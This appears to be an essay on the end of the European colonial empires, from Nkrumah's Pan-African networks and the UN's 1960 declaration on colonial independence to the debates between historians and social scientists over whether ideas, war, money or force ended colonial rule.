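Kwame Nkrumah, a teacher from the Gold Coast, admired the newspaper editor Nnamdi Azikiwe and in 1935 followed his path to Lincoln University, a black college in Pennsylvania. During his ten years in the United States, Nkrumah met C. L. R. James, and he later wrote that James taught him how an underground movement worked. When Nkrumah left for London in 1945, James gave him a letter of introduction to George Padmore. Within five months Nkrumah and Padmore were organising the fifth Pan-African Congress.

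The Fifth Pan-African Congress met in Manchester in October 1945, with about 90 delegates. Some were trade unionists already in Europe for an international labour conference, which spared the organisers fares they could not have afforded. Hardly anyone came from the French, Belgian or Portuguese colonies. Du Bois, then 77, chaired the congress, but younger Africans and West Indians shaped the proceedings. The congress demanded autonomy and independence for black Africa and warned that Africans might have to use force as a last resort. Nkrumah drafted a declaration calling on colonial workers to use strikes and boycotts. British newspapers gave the congress little coverage.

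In 1947 the United Gold Coast Convention, a party of lawyers and businessmen, needed a full-time organiser. Ako Adjei, a lawyer who had known Nkrumah abroad, recommended him. Nkrumah arrived in December and proposed opening branches all over the country, then organising demonstrations, boycotts and strikes. In February 1948 police in Accra shot three former soldiers dead during a march, and riots broke out. The British detained Nkrumah and five colleagues, and found an unsigned British Communist Party membership card on Nkrumah.

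Nkrumah founded his own party in 1949. In January 1950 he launched a campaign of strikes and boycotts that he called Positive Action, and he credited Gandhi with the method. The British jailed him, but his party won the election of February 1951 and the governor released him to lead the government.

Nkrumah's contacts had given him training, a method and the job that brought him home, but they had not produced the discontent he organised. A local chief, Nii Kwabena Bonne, had already led a boycott of expensive imported goods, and former soldiers were marching over pensions and jobs. Without Nkrumah, there would probably still have been riots in 1948, but the lawyers who led the Convention might have settled for slower reform.

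### Bandung and Accra

By 1955 some of the people who had met in Brussels were running governments. That April, 29 governments from Asia and Africa sent delegations to Bandung in Indonesia. In his opening speech, President Sukarno reminded the delegates that some of them had first met at the League against Imperialism's congress. Nehru attended as India's prime minister. Only six of the governments were African, and two of those, Sudan and the Gold Coast, were not yet independent.

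The delegates at Bandung declared colonialism "in all its manifestations" an evil that should end speedily, and supported independence for Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. The phrase was a compromise, reached after Ceylon's prime minister asked why they were condemning Western colonialism but not Soviet control of Eastern Europe, which embarrassed China and annoyed Nehru. Representatives of Algeria's FLN attended without a vote and lobbied for support, which was more than petitioners had been able to do in Paris in 1919. Governments, unlike exiles, could also raise colonial questions at the United Nations.

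Ghana gave African movements a base of their own after it became independent in 1957. Padmore moved to Accra as Nkrumah's adviser and helped organise the All-African Peoples' Conference there in December 1958. About 300 delegates came from 28 countries and colonies, and parties and trade unions sent most of them. Tom Mboya, a 28-year-old Kenyan union leader, chaired the conference and told the Europeans to "scram from Africa".

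Delegates to the 1958 All-African Peoples' Conference in Accra disagreed about violence. Nkrumah recommended Gandhi's methods, which had worked for him, but the Algerians, including Frantz Fanon, had been at war for four years. The movements faced different opponents, and Ghana's experience was a poor guide for people facing a large settler population. The conference backed both peaceful movements and those that had to answer violence with violence. Ghana afterwards gave several movements money, offices and training.

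### What the police achieved

Colonial governments knew a great deal about these circles. In 1927 the British intercepted a letter that a British delegate wrote from his Brussels hotel on the first evening of the congress. Petersson repeats Nehru's story that a French agent attended with blackened skin, posing as a black delegate.

France had a surveillance service, the CAI, whose full name referred to the "control" and "assistance" of natives of the colonies. Bollenot (2025), in *« Signalé comme suspect »*, dates its surveillance from 1915 to 1945 and finds that it watched people, including French citizens, because they weren't white. The CAI relied on informers inside the movements. The Graduate Institute's *Anticolonialism, Surveillance and Intimacy in Interwar France* (2019) recounts how Goebel identified some of them by searching thousands of digitised police reports. Quite a few were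 also genuine activists. The police had offered them money, citizenship or help overcoming official obstacles to marrying French women. Goebel often could not tell which side an informer was on.

Infiltration was a good way to learn about a movement but an unreliable way to stop it, because an informer who wanted to stay useful had to go to meetings, give speeches and recruit people. Suspicion of informers must have made activists more cautious, although that is hard to measure from reports the informers wrote.

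Arrests and bans did more damage. Within weeks of the Brussels congress, French police arrested Lamine Senghor, a Senegalese war veteran and one of its best speakers. He already had tuberculosis and died that November. The government banned the Étoile in 1929, and Messali had to rebuild it under another name.

Deportation often moved activists to places where they could do more damage to colonial rule. In May 1930 Vietnamese students demonstrated in Paris against the death sentences that followed the Yen Bai revolt. France sent 19 of them home, including Ta Thu Thau, who became a leading revolutionary in Saigon and won a seat on its city council. In 1933 the Nazi government deported Padmore, then a communist organiser in Hamburg, to Britain. He broke with Moscow soon afterwards and spent most of the next two decades in London working against the British Empire.

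Belgium kept nearly all Congolese out of the metropole. In *Belgian colonial rule and lagging elite formation*, Tödt (2021) gives this as the reason no anti-imperial movement of colonial workers, students or former soldiers grew up in Belgium as it did in France and Britain. The policy was more effective than anything the French police did, but it worked only while the Congolese had nowhere else to go, and by 1958 they could go to Accra.

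Patrice Lumumba attended the All-African Peoples' Conference in Accra in December 1958. Joseph Kasavubu, the leader of ABAKO, had also planned to go, but officials reportedly found fault with his vaccination papers. Lumumba met Nkrumah at the conference and joined its permanent committee. On 28 December he reported back to a crowd of several thousand in Léopoldville and told them that independence was a right, not a gift from Belgium. Riots broke out in the city a week later, after the authorities banned a meeting of ABAKO, a rival of Lumumba's party. Léopoldville was also full of unemployed young men, so his speech was at most one cause among several.

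## How did colonial rule lose its legitimacy at the United Nations?

In December 1958, Patrice Lumumba told a crowd in Léopoldville that independence was a right, though no treaty yet gave colonies that right. Two years later, 89 governments voted for a United Nations declaration claiming that right for them, and none voted against. The remaining colonial powers had much stronger armies than the movements they faced, but most abstained rather than defend colonial rule in a vote. Governments had been arguing about the wording of such promises since 1941.

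### Promises with exceptions

In August 1941 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met on a warship off Newfoundland and agreed on a statement of common aims, the Atlantic Charter. *Text of the Atlantic Charter* states that the two leaders respected "the right of all peoples to choose the form of government" under which they lived, and wished to see self-government restored to those who had lost it by force.

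Churchill soon narrowed the Atlantic Charter's promise of self-government. On 9 September 1941, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he told the House of Commons that he and Roosevelt had been thinking mainly of the European nations under Nazi rule. He called self-government in the British Empire "quite a separate problem", on which Britain had already made its own declarations. Two days later, the Labour politician Reginald Sorensen told ministers that the speech had caused "very great dismay" (Hansard, 1941). Churchill did not change his position. In 1945, when another member asked him whether Americans agreed that the Charter excluded half the human race, he replied that Britain was already fulfilling the Charter's principles by gradually extending self-government (Hansard, *Atlantic Charter*).

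Roosevelt said publicly in 1942 that the Atlantic Charter applied to the whole world, and many colonial subjects read it that way. In 1943 the African National Congress explained point by point what the Charter's promises would mean for Africans in South Africa. The same year, American officials drafted a declaration on independence for colonies, but the British government rejected it as a threat to its control.

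The founders of the United Nations were cautious about self-determination in 1945. At Soviet urging, they included it among the organisation's purposes, but Chapter I of the UN Charter calls it a "principle" on which to base friendly relations and does not say who has a right to what. The same chapter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", a clause that colonial governments relied on for the next thirty years.

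The founders also divided dependent territories into two groups. United Nations' *Chapter XII* set "self-government or independence" as the goal for trust territories, of which there were only eleven, most of them former League of Nations mandates. United Nations' *Chapter XI* covers all the other colonies and does not mention independence. The countries that ruled them accepted a "sacred trust" to develop self-government in ways that suited each people's "stage of advancement", without any deadline. They also had to send the UN statistics on economic, social and educational conditions, unless security or constitutional considerations prevented it.

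### The duty to report

The seemingly harmless duty to send statistics gave critics of empire a reason to discuss every colony every year. In 1946 eight governments named more than 70 territories on which they would report. The General Assembly set up a committee to study the reports and began asking for political information as well. *Portugal and the UN* (Reis, 2013) quotes a Belgian diplomat who complained that the modest requests of 1946 had become clearly political by 1947, and that any concession only led to new demands.

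Belgium responded with what diplomats called the "Belgian thesis". Many independent states also ruled native peoples who lacked full rights, so Belgium demanded that the UN ask about all such peoples, not only those in colonies. The United States, Australia and several Latin American countries opposed the demand because they did not want foreigners inspecting how they treated their own native populations. Reis thinks the Belgians had a point about the facts but chose their tactics badly.

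Portugal denied having colonies. It had renamed them "overseas provinces" in its constitution a few years before joining the UN in December 1955. When the Secretary-General asked in 1956 which dependent territories it administered, it answered that there were none. Some hard-liners in António Salazar's dictatorship had objected to the new name because it looked like a concession to foreign opinion. They were right, because a government confident in the idea of colonies would not have needed to rename them.

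Portugal's denial worked well at first. Its diplomats argued that the UN could not judge a member's constitution, and many governments valued the rule against outside interference. That rule protected them from the kind of criticism that the Belgians' argument had exposed them to. In 1957 the Assembly split 35 to 35 on whether to pursue the matter, and Portugal had already persuaded it to treat the question as important enough to need a two-thirds majority.

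### The declaration of December 1960

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a declaration against colonialism in September 1960. African and Asian governments preferred to write their own, which 43 of them sponsored, according to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1514*. The Assembly adopted their version on 14 December by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions.

The United Nations' *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), or Resolution 1514, goes much further than the Charter. It treats foreign domination as a denial of human rights and self-determination as a right of all peoples. It calls for "immediate steps" to transfer all powers, without conditions, to the peoples of territories that were not yet independent. It also rejects the colonial powers' usual excuse for delay, which Belgium had used in the Congo, by stating that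 a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should "never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

Australia, Belgium, Britain, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States abstained. According to *Decolonization at the UNGA* (2024), published by Ethics & International Affairs, the Americans abstained at Britain's request, although other governments had expected them to vote in favour. Zelma George, a black member of the American delegation, stood up and applauded the result.

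The declaration was not legally binding, and it left open which territories it covered. The next day the Assembly adopted Resolution 1541, which tested whether a territory was geographically separate and ethnically or culturally different from the country governing it. The text, reproduced on Refworld, makes reporting an international obligation until a territory reaches full self-government. Together with the resolution that listed Portugal's territories, it prevented governments from ending their obligation by renaming their colonies. The Soviet bloc abstained on Resolution 1541, which accepted alternatives to independence.

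In 1961 the Assembly created a special committee to monitor how governments carried out the declaration. It soon had 24 members and heard petitioners from the colonies. One British official expected it to be "an infernal nuisance". *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s* describes how, from 1967, the committee urged governments to support armed liberation movements in southern Africa. Britain and the United States left the committee permanently in 1971.

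### Did this norm spread like others?

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published a model of how norms, or shared standards of proper conduct, take hold among states. A norm emerges when committed campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. It usually reaches a tipping point once about a third of all states have adopted it, especially if they include states whose cooperation is essential. A norm cascade follows, in which other governments quickly adopt the norm to look respectable, even if no one has persuaded them. Finally, states internalise the norm, and officials obey it without much debate. One of their examples was the ban on landmines, which about 60 states supported by May 1997 and 124 signed that December.

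Much of the UN's history on colonialism fits a model in which a few states promote a norm until support reaches a tipping point, after which others go along to protect their reputations. Reis calls India a norm entrepreneur, and Portuguese diplomats privately hoped that African delegates would tire of Indian leadership. The 35 governments that voted against Portugal in 1957 made up 44 per cent of the membership, so the tipping point had probably passed by then. Concern for reputation also explains why Britain, France and Belgium abstained on a declaration they disliked instead of voting against it. By about 1970 a British official was advising that Britain had "more to gain than lose" from admitting that some right to self-determination existed.

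But the model describes existing states that change their minds, and the UN was also gaining new members. It had 51 members in 1945, 60 in 1950, 76 at the end of 1955 and 82 in 1958. Seventeen newly independent states, all African except Cyprus, joined in 1960 and brought the total to 99. Nobody had to persuade these governments that colonial rule was wrong. A sceptic can therefore argue that decolonization produced the norm by creating the states that voted for it. *Self-Determination, Human Rights, and the End of Empire in the 1970s* makes a similar argument about the human rights covenants of 1966, calling them "the result, not the cause" of the collapse of empires.

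The votes give some support to each view.

| Question before the General Assembly | UN members | Against the colonial power | For it | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal's reporting, 1957 | 80 | 35 | 35 | 5 |
| Algeria, December 1958 | 82 | 35 | 18 | 28 |
| Resolution 1514, December 1960 | 99 | 89 | 0 | 9 |
| Portugal's territories, December 1960 | 99 | 68 | 6 | 17 |
| Algeria, December 1960 | 99 | 63 | 8 | 27 |

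Resolution 1514 did not depend on the votes of the 17 countries that joined in 1960. At least 72 of the other 82 members also voted for it, including the Netherlands, which still ruled western New Guinea. In votes on Portugal, the anticolonial side gained 33 votes in under four years, but only 20 countries joined in that time, so at least 13 of the extra votes came from older members. This comparison is rough because the two votes on Portugal were not on identical questions. The newcomers may also have changed how others voted, because a government has less reason to oppose a text that is certain to pass.

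Most of colonial Asia and much of Africa had become independent before the UN General Assembly adopted its declaration on colonial independence in December 1960, so the declaration cannot have caused their independence. Anyone who thinks the norm against colonial rule helped end those empires has to show that it was already influencing events in the 1950s or earlier.

### Three replies

In *Individual Rights and the Making of the International System* (2013), Christian Reus-Smit traces colonial rule's loss of legitimacy to the UN debates on human rights. He asks why empire disappeared as an institution, rather than why particular empires fell. In his account, delegates from newly independent states tied self-determination to individual rights, which Western governments had already endorsed. They argued that people without a say in how they were governed could not be secure in any other right.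 In 1952 the General Assembly decided that the planned human rights covenants should include self-determination. A committee approved the article in 1955 by 33 votes to 12, with 13 abstentions, when the UN had only 60 members.

Delegates had agreed the crucial article of the 1966 covenants eleven years before the Assembly adopted them, but this answers only the simplest version of the sceptic's argument. India, Pakistan and Indonesia could take part in the debates on that article only because they were already independent. The first colonies to leave probably helped to build a norm that made it harder for colonial powers to hold on to the rest.

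Neta Crawford's *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) traces the decline of colonialism through centuries of ethical argument, beginning with campaigns against slavery and forced labour. Each campaign made some part of colonial rule look less normal. Rulers began to claim that they governed for the good of their subjects, and under the League of Nations they had to send reports on their mandates to prove it. Once rulers had accepted that standard, critics could show that they were failing to meet it.

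Crawford's theory explains very well why a duty to send statistics became so troublesome for Belgium and Portugal. It explains less well why so many colonies became independent between 1945 and 1965. Ethical arguments had been around for generations, so they can't account for that timing by themselves, but the wars and costs of those decades could.

In *Worldmaking after Empire*, Adom Getachew argues that anticolonial politicians described colonial rule as a kind of enslavement and turned a minor principle of the Charter into a right. She disagrees that a European norm simply spread to more countries. Shah, in *Decolonizing Sanctions*, takes up this "reinvention of self-determination" and distinguishes independence from a further protection against economic control by former rulers. Basu Mellish, in *UN Resolution 1514*, makes a related case that postcolonial states replaced the Western rules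 for deciding who could be sovereign. The clause about preparedness is good evidence for both Getachew and Basu Mellish, because it abolished the old test of civilisation instead of extending it to new applicants.

### Algeria: winning the argument while losing the war

France treated Algeria as part of its national territory and told the UN that it had no right to discuss the war there. In September 1955 the General Assembly put Algeria on its agenda anyway, by 28 votes to 27, and the French delegation walked out.

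*Decolonization Struggles at the United Nations* (Saeed, 2021) identifies two opposing ways of speaking about Algeria in United Nations debates. France and its supporters presented French rule as a civilising project that brought development. The Algerians' supporters answered that imperial rule was illegitimate everywhere, whatever development it brought. Both sides appealed to human rights. In December 1958, a resolution recognising Algeria's right to independence fell one vote short of a two-thirds majority. Two years later, the General Assembly passed a resolution recognising the Algerians' right to self-determination, which explicitly cited the Charter's article on self-determination, according to a United Nations survey of its own practice.

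Algeria became independent in July 1962, even though the French army had largely crushed the FLN's forces inside the country. Saeed treats the UN as a critical place where colonial empires lost their legitimacy even while winning on the battlefield. However, Charles de Gaulle had offered Algerians self-determination in September 1959, fifteen months before the Assembly's resolution, and he had pressing reasons at home to end an expensive and divisive war. The annual debates probably mattered more by making it awkward for allies to support France. The United States, for instance, abstained in 1958 instead of voting with France.

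### Portugal holds out

Portugal continued to resist after the defeats of 1960. Its diplomats said that the Assembly had illegally rewritten the Charter, and that if distance made a territory a colony, then Hawaii and Alaska were colonies too. Salazar called the new majority a riotous mob. Foreign hostility also helped his government denounce its critics at home as traitors.

Portugal could lose votes in the General Assembly without facing sanctions as long as a friendly government was ready to block them in the Security Council. Under John F. Kennedy, the United States voted against Portugal in March 1961, but from 1962 it became more accommodating, largely because it needed the air base in the Azores. Britain and France also helped to soften resolutions or threatened to veto them. In 1963 the Portuguese foreign minister, Alberto Franco Nogueira, held talks with African governments. When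 American and Brazilian diplomats asked him privately what Portugal could offer, he said that it would do nothing or that he didn't know.

Reis argues that attention at the UN helped start the war in Angola, since weak rebel groups needed to know that they had foreign support. Holden Roberto, who led the rising in the north, had attended the General Assembly and told his followers that international soldiers would help them. The rising began on 15 March 1961, the day the Security Council was due to discuss Portugal, which is good evidence that the UN influenced when the rebels acted. But Angolans also had their own reasons to revolt. Cotton growers had already risen against forced cultivation that January.

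Portugal became increasingly isolated. In 1972 the Assembly recognised the armed movements as the representatives of their peoples, and many delegates left the hall when Nogueira's successor, Rui Patrício, began to speak. In September 1973 the rebels in Guinea-Bissau declared independence, and most states recognised it while Portuguese troops were still there. That December, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of the Declaration on the Granting of Independence* (1973), only five of 135 members voted against a resolution to carry out the 1960 declaration.

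Portugal's government had claimed that the country was a single state with no colonies, so it could not bargain over one territory without putting the rest in doubt. In 1973 Marcello Caetano, Salazar's successor, told General António de Spínola that he would rather lose the war in Guinea than negotiate. Army officers, worn out by thirteen years of war, overthrew Caetano in April 1974. Spínola then hoped for a slow transfer of power, possibly with Angola remaining tied to Portugal, but Reis thinks international pressure strengthened the officers who wanted to leave quickly. The norm against colonial rule left the new government with little foreign support for staying in Africa, though it had not forced Portugal out.

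### Whom the norm left out

The governments that voted for Resolution 1514 protected themselves against secession. The resolution's sixth paragraph condemns any attempt to disrupt "the national unity and the territorial integrity of a country". The reason was clear in December 1960, because Katanga had declared itself independent of the Congo five months earlier. African governments agreed in 1964 to keep the borders they had inherited. When Biafra tried to leave Nigeria in 1967, only a few states recognised it, and Nigeria won it back by force in 1970.

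The test in Resolution 1541 also left out peoples such as the Tibetans and Kurds, whose rulers were not overseas. The UN thus rejected Belgium's request to consider subject peoples inside independent states. This exclusion also helps explain how 89 governments could agree, since most could condemn overseas empires without risking their own territory.

People outside these limits also used the language of self-determination. A further UN declaration in 1970 linked self-determination to a government that represents the whole population, and Estonian activists later cited UN texts when asking for help to remove Soviet troops. States still disagree about how far the right extends. The International Peace Institute's *Competing Claims* finds no consensus that the right exists beyond classical colonialism and the annexation of one country's territory by another. Yet at least half of the wars it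 surveyed involved groups that claimed the right.

### The remaining territories

Western Sahara is the most populous of the 17 places still on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories in 2026. Spain handed it to Morocco and Mauritania in 1975 without asking the inhabitants, and Morocco now controls most of it. The UN spent decades trying to arrange a referendum on independence. In October 2025 the Security Council instead backed Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for talks, while still calling for a solution that provided for self-determination.

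The International Court of Justice has also applied the 1960 declaration to a colony's borders before independence. In 2019 it advised that Britain had unlawfully separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to give up sovereignty over the islands while keeping the military base on Diego Garcia under a long lease.

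Governments also argue about which places belong on the list. In October 2024 an Assembly committee approved wording that covered any territory "not yet" independent under the UN's resolutions. Ethics & International Affairs reports that the United States abstained because the wording might reopen the status of many places, possibly including Puerto Rico, which came off the list in the early 1950s. In 2023 the special committee had affirmed Puerto Ricans' right to "self-determination and independence". In a non-binding vote the following year, about 57 per cent of those who took part chose US statehood.

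## Did ideas end the empires, or did war, money and force?

The UN General Assembly condemned colonial rule at a time when the colonial powers had other reasons to leave. Britain had come out of the Second World War deep in debt, France had lost one colonial war and was fighting another, and in many colonies officials could no longer count on local cooperation. Scholars who stress these pressures doubt that the claim to self-determination had much effect by itself. It is hard to tell whether they are right, because most of the empires ended within about thirty years and almost all the possible causes occurred in the same period.

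### Collaborators, power, profit and legitimacy

In a theory he first presented at Oxford in 1969, the British historian Ronald Robinson argued that empires depended on people in the colonies who chose to work with them. In his account, chiefs, merchants, clerks and soldiers helped Europeans build their empires cheaply and then keep them, and colonial rule ended when nationalists drew enough of these people away. If he is right, independence should come soon after cooperation breaks down, and at different times in different colonies. The Congo fits, since boycotts made the area around Léopoldville ungovernable in 1959, a year before independence. So does India, where as many as 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in February 1946 and the British could no longer be sure that Indian forces would put down a revolt.

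Robinson's theory leaves open why collaborators changed sides. A clerk might have done so because prices had outrun his pay, because he expected the British to leave anyway, or because he had come to think foreign rule was wrong. Gandhi had also said that the English held India only with Indian help, and he concluded that the main task was to persuade Indians to withdraw it. Much of the effect of ideas could therefore have come from changing what collaborators were willing to do.

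The Oxford historian John Darwin looks mainly outside the colonies for the causes of the British Empire's end. *The End of the British Empire* asks whether Britain had become too weak in a world of superpowers, whether colonial nationalism had become overwhelming, or whether the British had decided they no longer needed an empire. Darwin's later work stresses world politics. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Empire Project*, he thinks the British system needed a passive East Asia, a balance of power in Europe and a neutral United States, none of which London controlled. The First World War upset the European balance and strengthened Japan, and British defeats in the Second World War did further damage. Public defeats could do the empire great harm because it rested, as the Boer general Jan Smuts observed in 1899, "more upon prestige and moral intimidation than upon true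 military strength" (quoted in Times Higher Education's review of *Unfinished Empire*).

On Darwin's account, colonies of a weakened power should become independent in clusters after major wars, even those with small nationalist movements. Asia after 1945 fits this well, as does Adria Lawrence's finding that unrest in French colonies broke out mainly where wartime occupation had broken French control. The delay in Africa is harder to explain, because Britain and France were much richer in 1960 than in 1945 and had spent heavily on African development in between. But greater wealth did not necessarily restore their standing. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States refused to help support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw from Egypt.

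The political scientist Erik Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner argued in 2011 that conquest stopped being profitable. New technology first gives some states a military advantage that makes expansion cheap. Labour costs then rise and the advantage shrinks, while a more developed economy gains less from seizing land, minerals or capital. If this is right, richer colonial powers should lose interest before poorer ones, and rulers should hold on longest to the colonies that are still profitable. Portugal, the poorest of the European colonial powers in Africa, was the last to leave, which supports the first prediction, but India, one of the most valuable colonies, was among the first to become independent, which counts against the second.

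A larger difficulty is that many colonies had never made their rulers much money. According to *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, an encyclopaedia article, only a few brought great riches, and most of those acquired after 1880 mattered little as markets or sources of raw materials. Falling returns can't explain why a government gave up a territory that had returned little from the start. Rising costs might, but nationalists caused some of those costs through strikes, boycotts and guerrilla war. A working paper, *The political economy of imperial trade policies* (2026), has collected data on tariff preferences, trade flows and voting rights for seven empires and 127 colonies between 1815 and 1960. It is about trade policy, but economists could use data like these to compare what colonies were worth to their rulers.

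Other scholars think that colonial rule ended because it lost its legitimacy, both in the colonies and among the rulers. In *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, a 1994 chapter, the sociologist David Strang argues that European states widened the gap between people at home and people in the colonies by giving their own citizens more political and social rights. Colonial politicians meanwhile took the nation-state as their model. Britain and France would not make their colonial subjects full citizens, and they were reluctant to crush movements that asked for what Europeans claimed for themselves. French fears of being outvoted by Africans support the point about citizenship. The camps and torture in Algeria and Kenya show that the reluctance to crush such movements had limits.

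If legitimacy mattered, rulers should sometimes have left colonies they could still hold by force. The aftermath of defeated revolts suggests that they did. German troops had crushed the Maji Maji rising by 1907, and the territory remained under European rule for another 54 years. British forces had largely defeated the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya by the end of 1956, and Kenya became independent seven years later. Madagascar became independent thirteen years after its 1947 rising. By the 1950s, a colonial power could defeat a revolt and still lose the colony. The balance of force inside the colony cannot explain this. A change in legitimacy could, but Britain's reduced standing or the expense of staying could explain it equally well.

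### Comparing territories year by year

A historian can make any of these explanations look convincing by choosing a few suitable cases. Event history analysis makes this harder because it covers many territories and includes the years in which they did not become independent. Each row of data records whether one territory became independent in one year, along with facts such as whether there was a war. Territories drop out of the data once they become independent, and the researcher estimates which facts made independence more likely for those that remain.

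Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, applied the method to Western overseas empires. He found that the rate of decolonization varied greatly between historical periods but hardly at all with how long a territory had been a colony. The Congo and Senegal, for example, became independent ten days apart, though the Congo had been a Belgian possession for 52 years and France had held its first town in Senegal, with interruptions, for about three centuries. Schools, newspapers and political clubs take time to develop, so if a colony became independent once its own society had matured enough, older colonies should have been more likely to leave in any given year. Strang concluded that the main causes lay outside the individual colony.

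Causes from outside a colony can include ideas. The possible outside causes Strang named were a single dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial argument, and diffusion, meaning that independence in one colony encouraged others. A colony's age is also a crude measure of what had happened inside it, since some governments built more schools in twenty years than others did in a century.

The most comprehensive test is *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, in which the sociologists Wimmer and Feinstein (2010) examined when the territories of 145 present-day countries became nation-states. They counted a territory as a nation-state once it controlled its own foreign policy and had a written constitution that based the state on a nation of equal citizens. A dictatorship counted if it claimed to rule in the people's name. The data also include countries such as Japan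 and Sweden, which became nation-states without leaving an empire. After accounting for other factors, they found no significant differences between the British, French, Ottoman and other imperial domains.

Wimmer and Feinstein found little support for several well-known theories. Territories with more railways, which they used as a sign of industrialisation, were no more likely to become nation-states. Spanish America broke away before it had any industry, and many African colonies did so with very little, while the industrial republics of the Soviet Union became independent only in 1991. Higher literacy did not make nation-states more likely either, worldwide or in Europe alone. This counts against Benedict Anderson's theory that reading in everyday languages let people imagine themselves as nations. Wimmer and Feinstein suggest that some rulers taught people to read while encouraging them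 to imagine other communities, such as the workers of the world or the loyal subjects of a monarch.

The literacy result is weaker evidence against Anderson than it looks. For many territories, the researchers had only a few historical estimates and had to fill in the years between them. Where people read newspapers aloud to their neighbours, the literacy rate is also a poor measure of how many people knew what the newspapers said. The result is better evidence against the simpler belief that a ruler who taught people to read would soon lose the territory.

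Wimmer and Feinstein also found no support for global diffusion, the idea that each new nation-state anywhere makes the next one more likely. But the number of nation-states worldwide rose over time, so their method could not separate the effect of that number from the effect of time itself. They themselves call the estimate "substantially meaningless", and we cannot use it to judge whether the UN norm against colonial rule had any effect.

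### What the odds ratios mean

Wimmer and Feinstein did find that nation-states were more likely to appear where nationalists had an organisation, where there was a war, and where other nation-states had recently appeared nearby or in the same empire. Other things being equal, the odds that a territory became a nation-state in a given year were about three times as high if it had a nationalist organisation (a coefficient of 1.087, which converts to an odds ratio of about 3.0).

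| Difference between two otherwise similar territories | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A national organisation exists | 1.087 | 3.0 |
| One more nation-state created in the neighbourhood in the past five years | 0.512 | 1.7 |
| One more war in the territory in the past year | 0.481 | 1.6 |
| One more war elsewhere in the empire in the past year | 0.297 | 1.3 |
| Thirty more years since the first national organisation | 0.210 | 1.2 |
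| One more nation-state created in the same empire in the past five years | 0.124 | 1.1 |

In Wimmer and Feinstein's data, a territory had on average a roughly 1 per cent chance of becoming a nation-state in any one year. If a territory without a national organisation had that chance, a similar territory with one would have a chance of about 2.9 per cent. If the second territory also had a war and one new nation-state next door, the three odds ratios would multiply to about eight, and its chance that year would be about 7.5 per cent.

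The small effect in the last row of the table can add up quickly. If ten other territories in the same empire had become nation-states within five years, a territory's odds of becoming one would be about three and a half times as high. France's African colonies were roughly in this position in late 1960. Wimmer and Feinstein also think that wars in one colony made a ruler more willing to leave others, and suggest that fighting in Kenya and Malaya helped speed up Ghana's independence.

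These figures do not show that founding an organisation tripled a colony's odds of independence. People may have founded organisations where the ruler was already weak or tolerant, and such a ruler would also have been more likely to leave. Wimmer and Feinstein measured everything one year before the outcome, which only partly deals with this problem. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When they compared each territory mainly with itself at other times, the coefficient rose from 1.087 to 3.60, which raises the odds ratio from about 3 to about 37. Both estimates are positive, but neither is precise enough to show how much a particular movement achieved. The rows of the table can't be ranked against each other, because the first compares having an organisation with having none, and the others depend on how many wars, states or years one adds.

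Another problem is that Wimmer and Feinstein included only countries that existed in 2001. This left out Kurdistan, Tibet and Western Sahara, where people had organised and claimed self-rule without getting a state. They argue that such cases are too few to change the results much, but leaving out failures tends to make organising look more effective than it was.

They also left much of the surge after 1945 unexplained. When the analysis treats each period separately, the odds in 1956–65 were about three times those of the previous decade and about fourteen times those of 1931–45, even after accounting for organisations, wars and recent new states. These estimates are rough, but something else had evidently changed. Wimmer and Feinstein mention American power, the growth of the world economy, the UN, and the declining popularity of colonies in Britain and France, but do not choose between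 them. They concede that their theory does not predict that rulers with the power to keep a territory might be unwilling to use it. In their account, Britain and France planned much of their departure from Africa and ended up supporting it. Darwin, in *Britain and Decolonisation*, asks whether the last British policies reflected an acceptance of decline or a hope of postponing it with timely concessions. The statistics cannot settle that either, because both policies ended in independence.

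Wimmer and Feinstein take the spread of nationalism as given and ask when nationalists could win. They compare this to a theory of selection without a theory of mutation, because they do not try to explain where nationalism came from beyond saying that political movements imitated Britain, France and the United States because these nation-states were so powerful. Their results are therefore about what happened once people had the idea. By the twentieth century nearly every colony had someone who had heard of national self-rule, so a comparison of colonies would find little effect of the idea even if independence depended on it.

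### Was the unrest nationalist?

In *Rethinking the End of Empire* (2024), Lynn Tesser criticises Andreas Wimmer and others for counting many unrelated kinds of unrest as nationalist mobilisation. People rebelled over land, religion or political participation, and local elites often wanted more autonomy for themselves without equal rights for everyone else. Tesser argues that the great powers turned these varied demands into demands for separate states, and she does not think that major wars made empires unworkable.

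Tesser argues that they did this partly because distant officials mistook varied unrest for nationalism, having seen little need to understand the politics of places they considered less civilised. Anderson described activists copying nationalism from one country to another, while Tesser thinks governments copied their own response, which was to recognise a new autonomous territory or state. Self-interest also played a part, as the powers encouraged national movements in one another's territories from 1815 onwards and some officials exaggerated how nationalist or separatist a revolt was.

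Wimmer and Feinstein's measure of nationalism gives her some support. They counted any organisation that claimed to represent the national community in whose name the territory was eventually governed, even if it wasn't strictly nationalist. By that definition the Indian National Congress would qualify from 1885, when its delegates were professing loyalty to the Crown and asking for fairer examinations. The definition also depends on knowing the outcome. A party that spoke for all of French West Africa would not qualify, because Senegal and Ivory Coast were later governed as separate nations.

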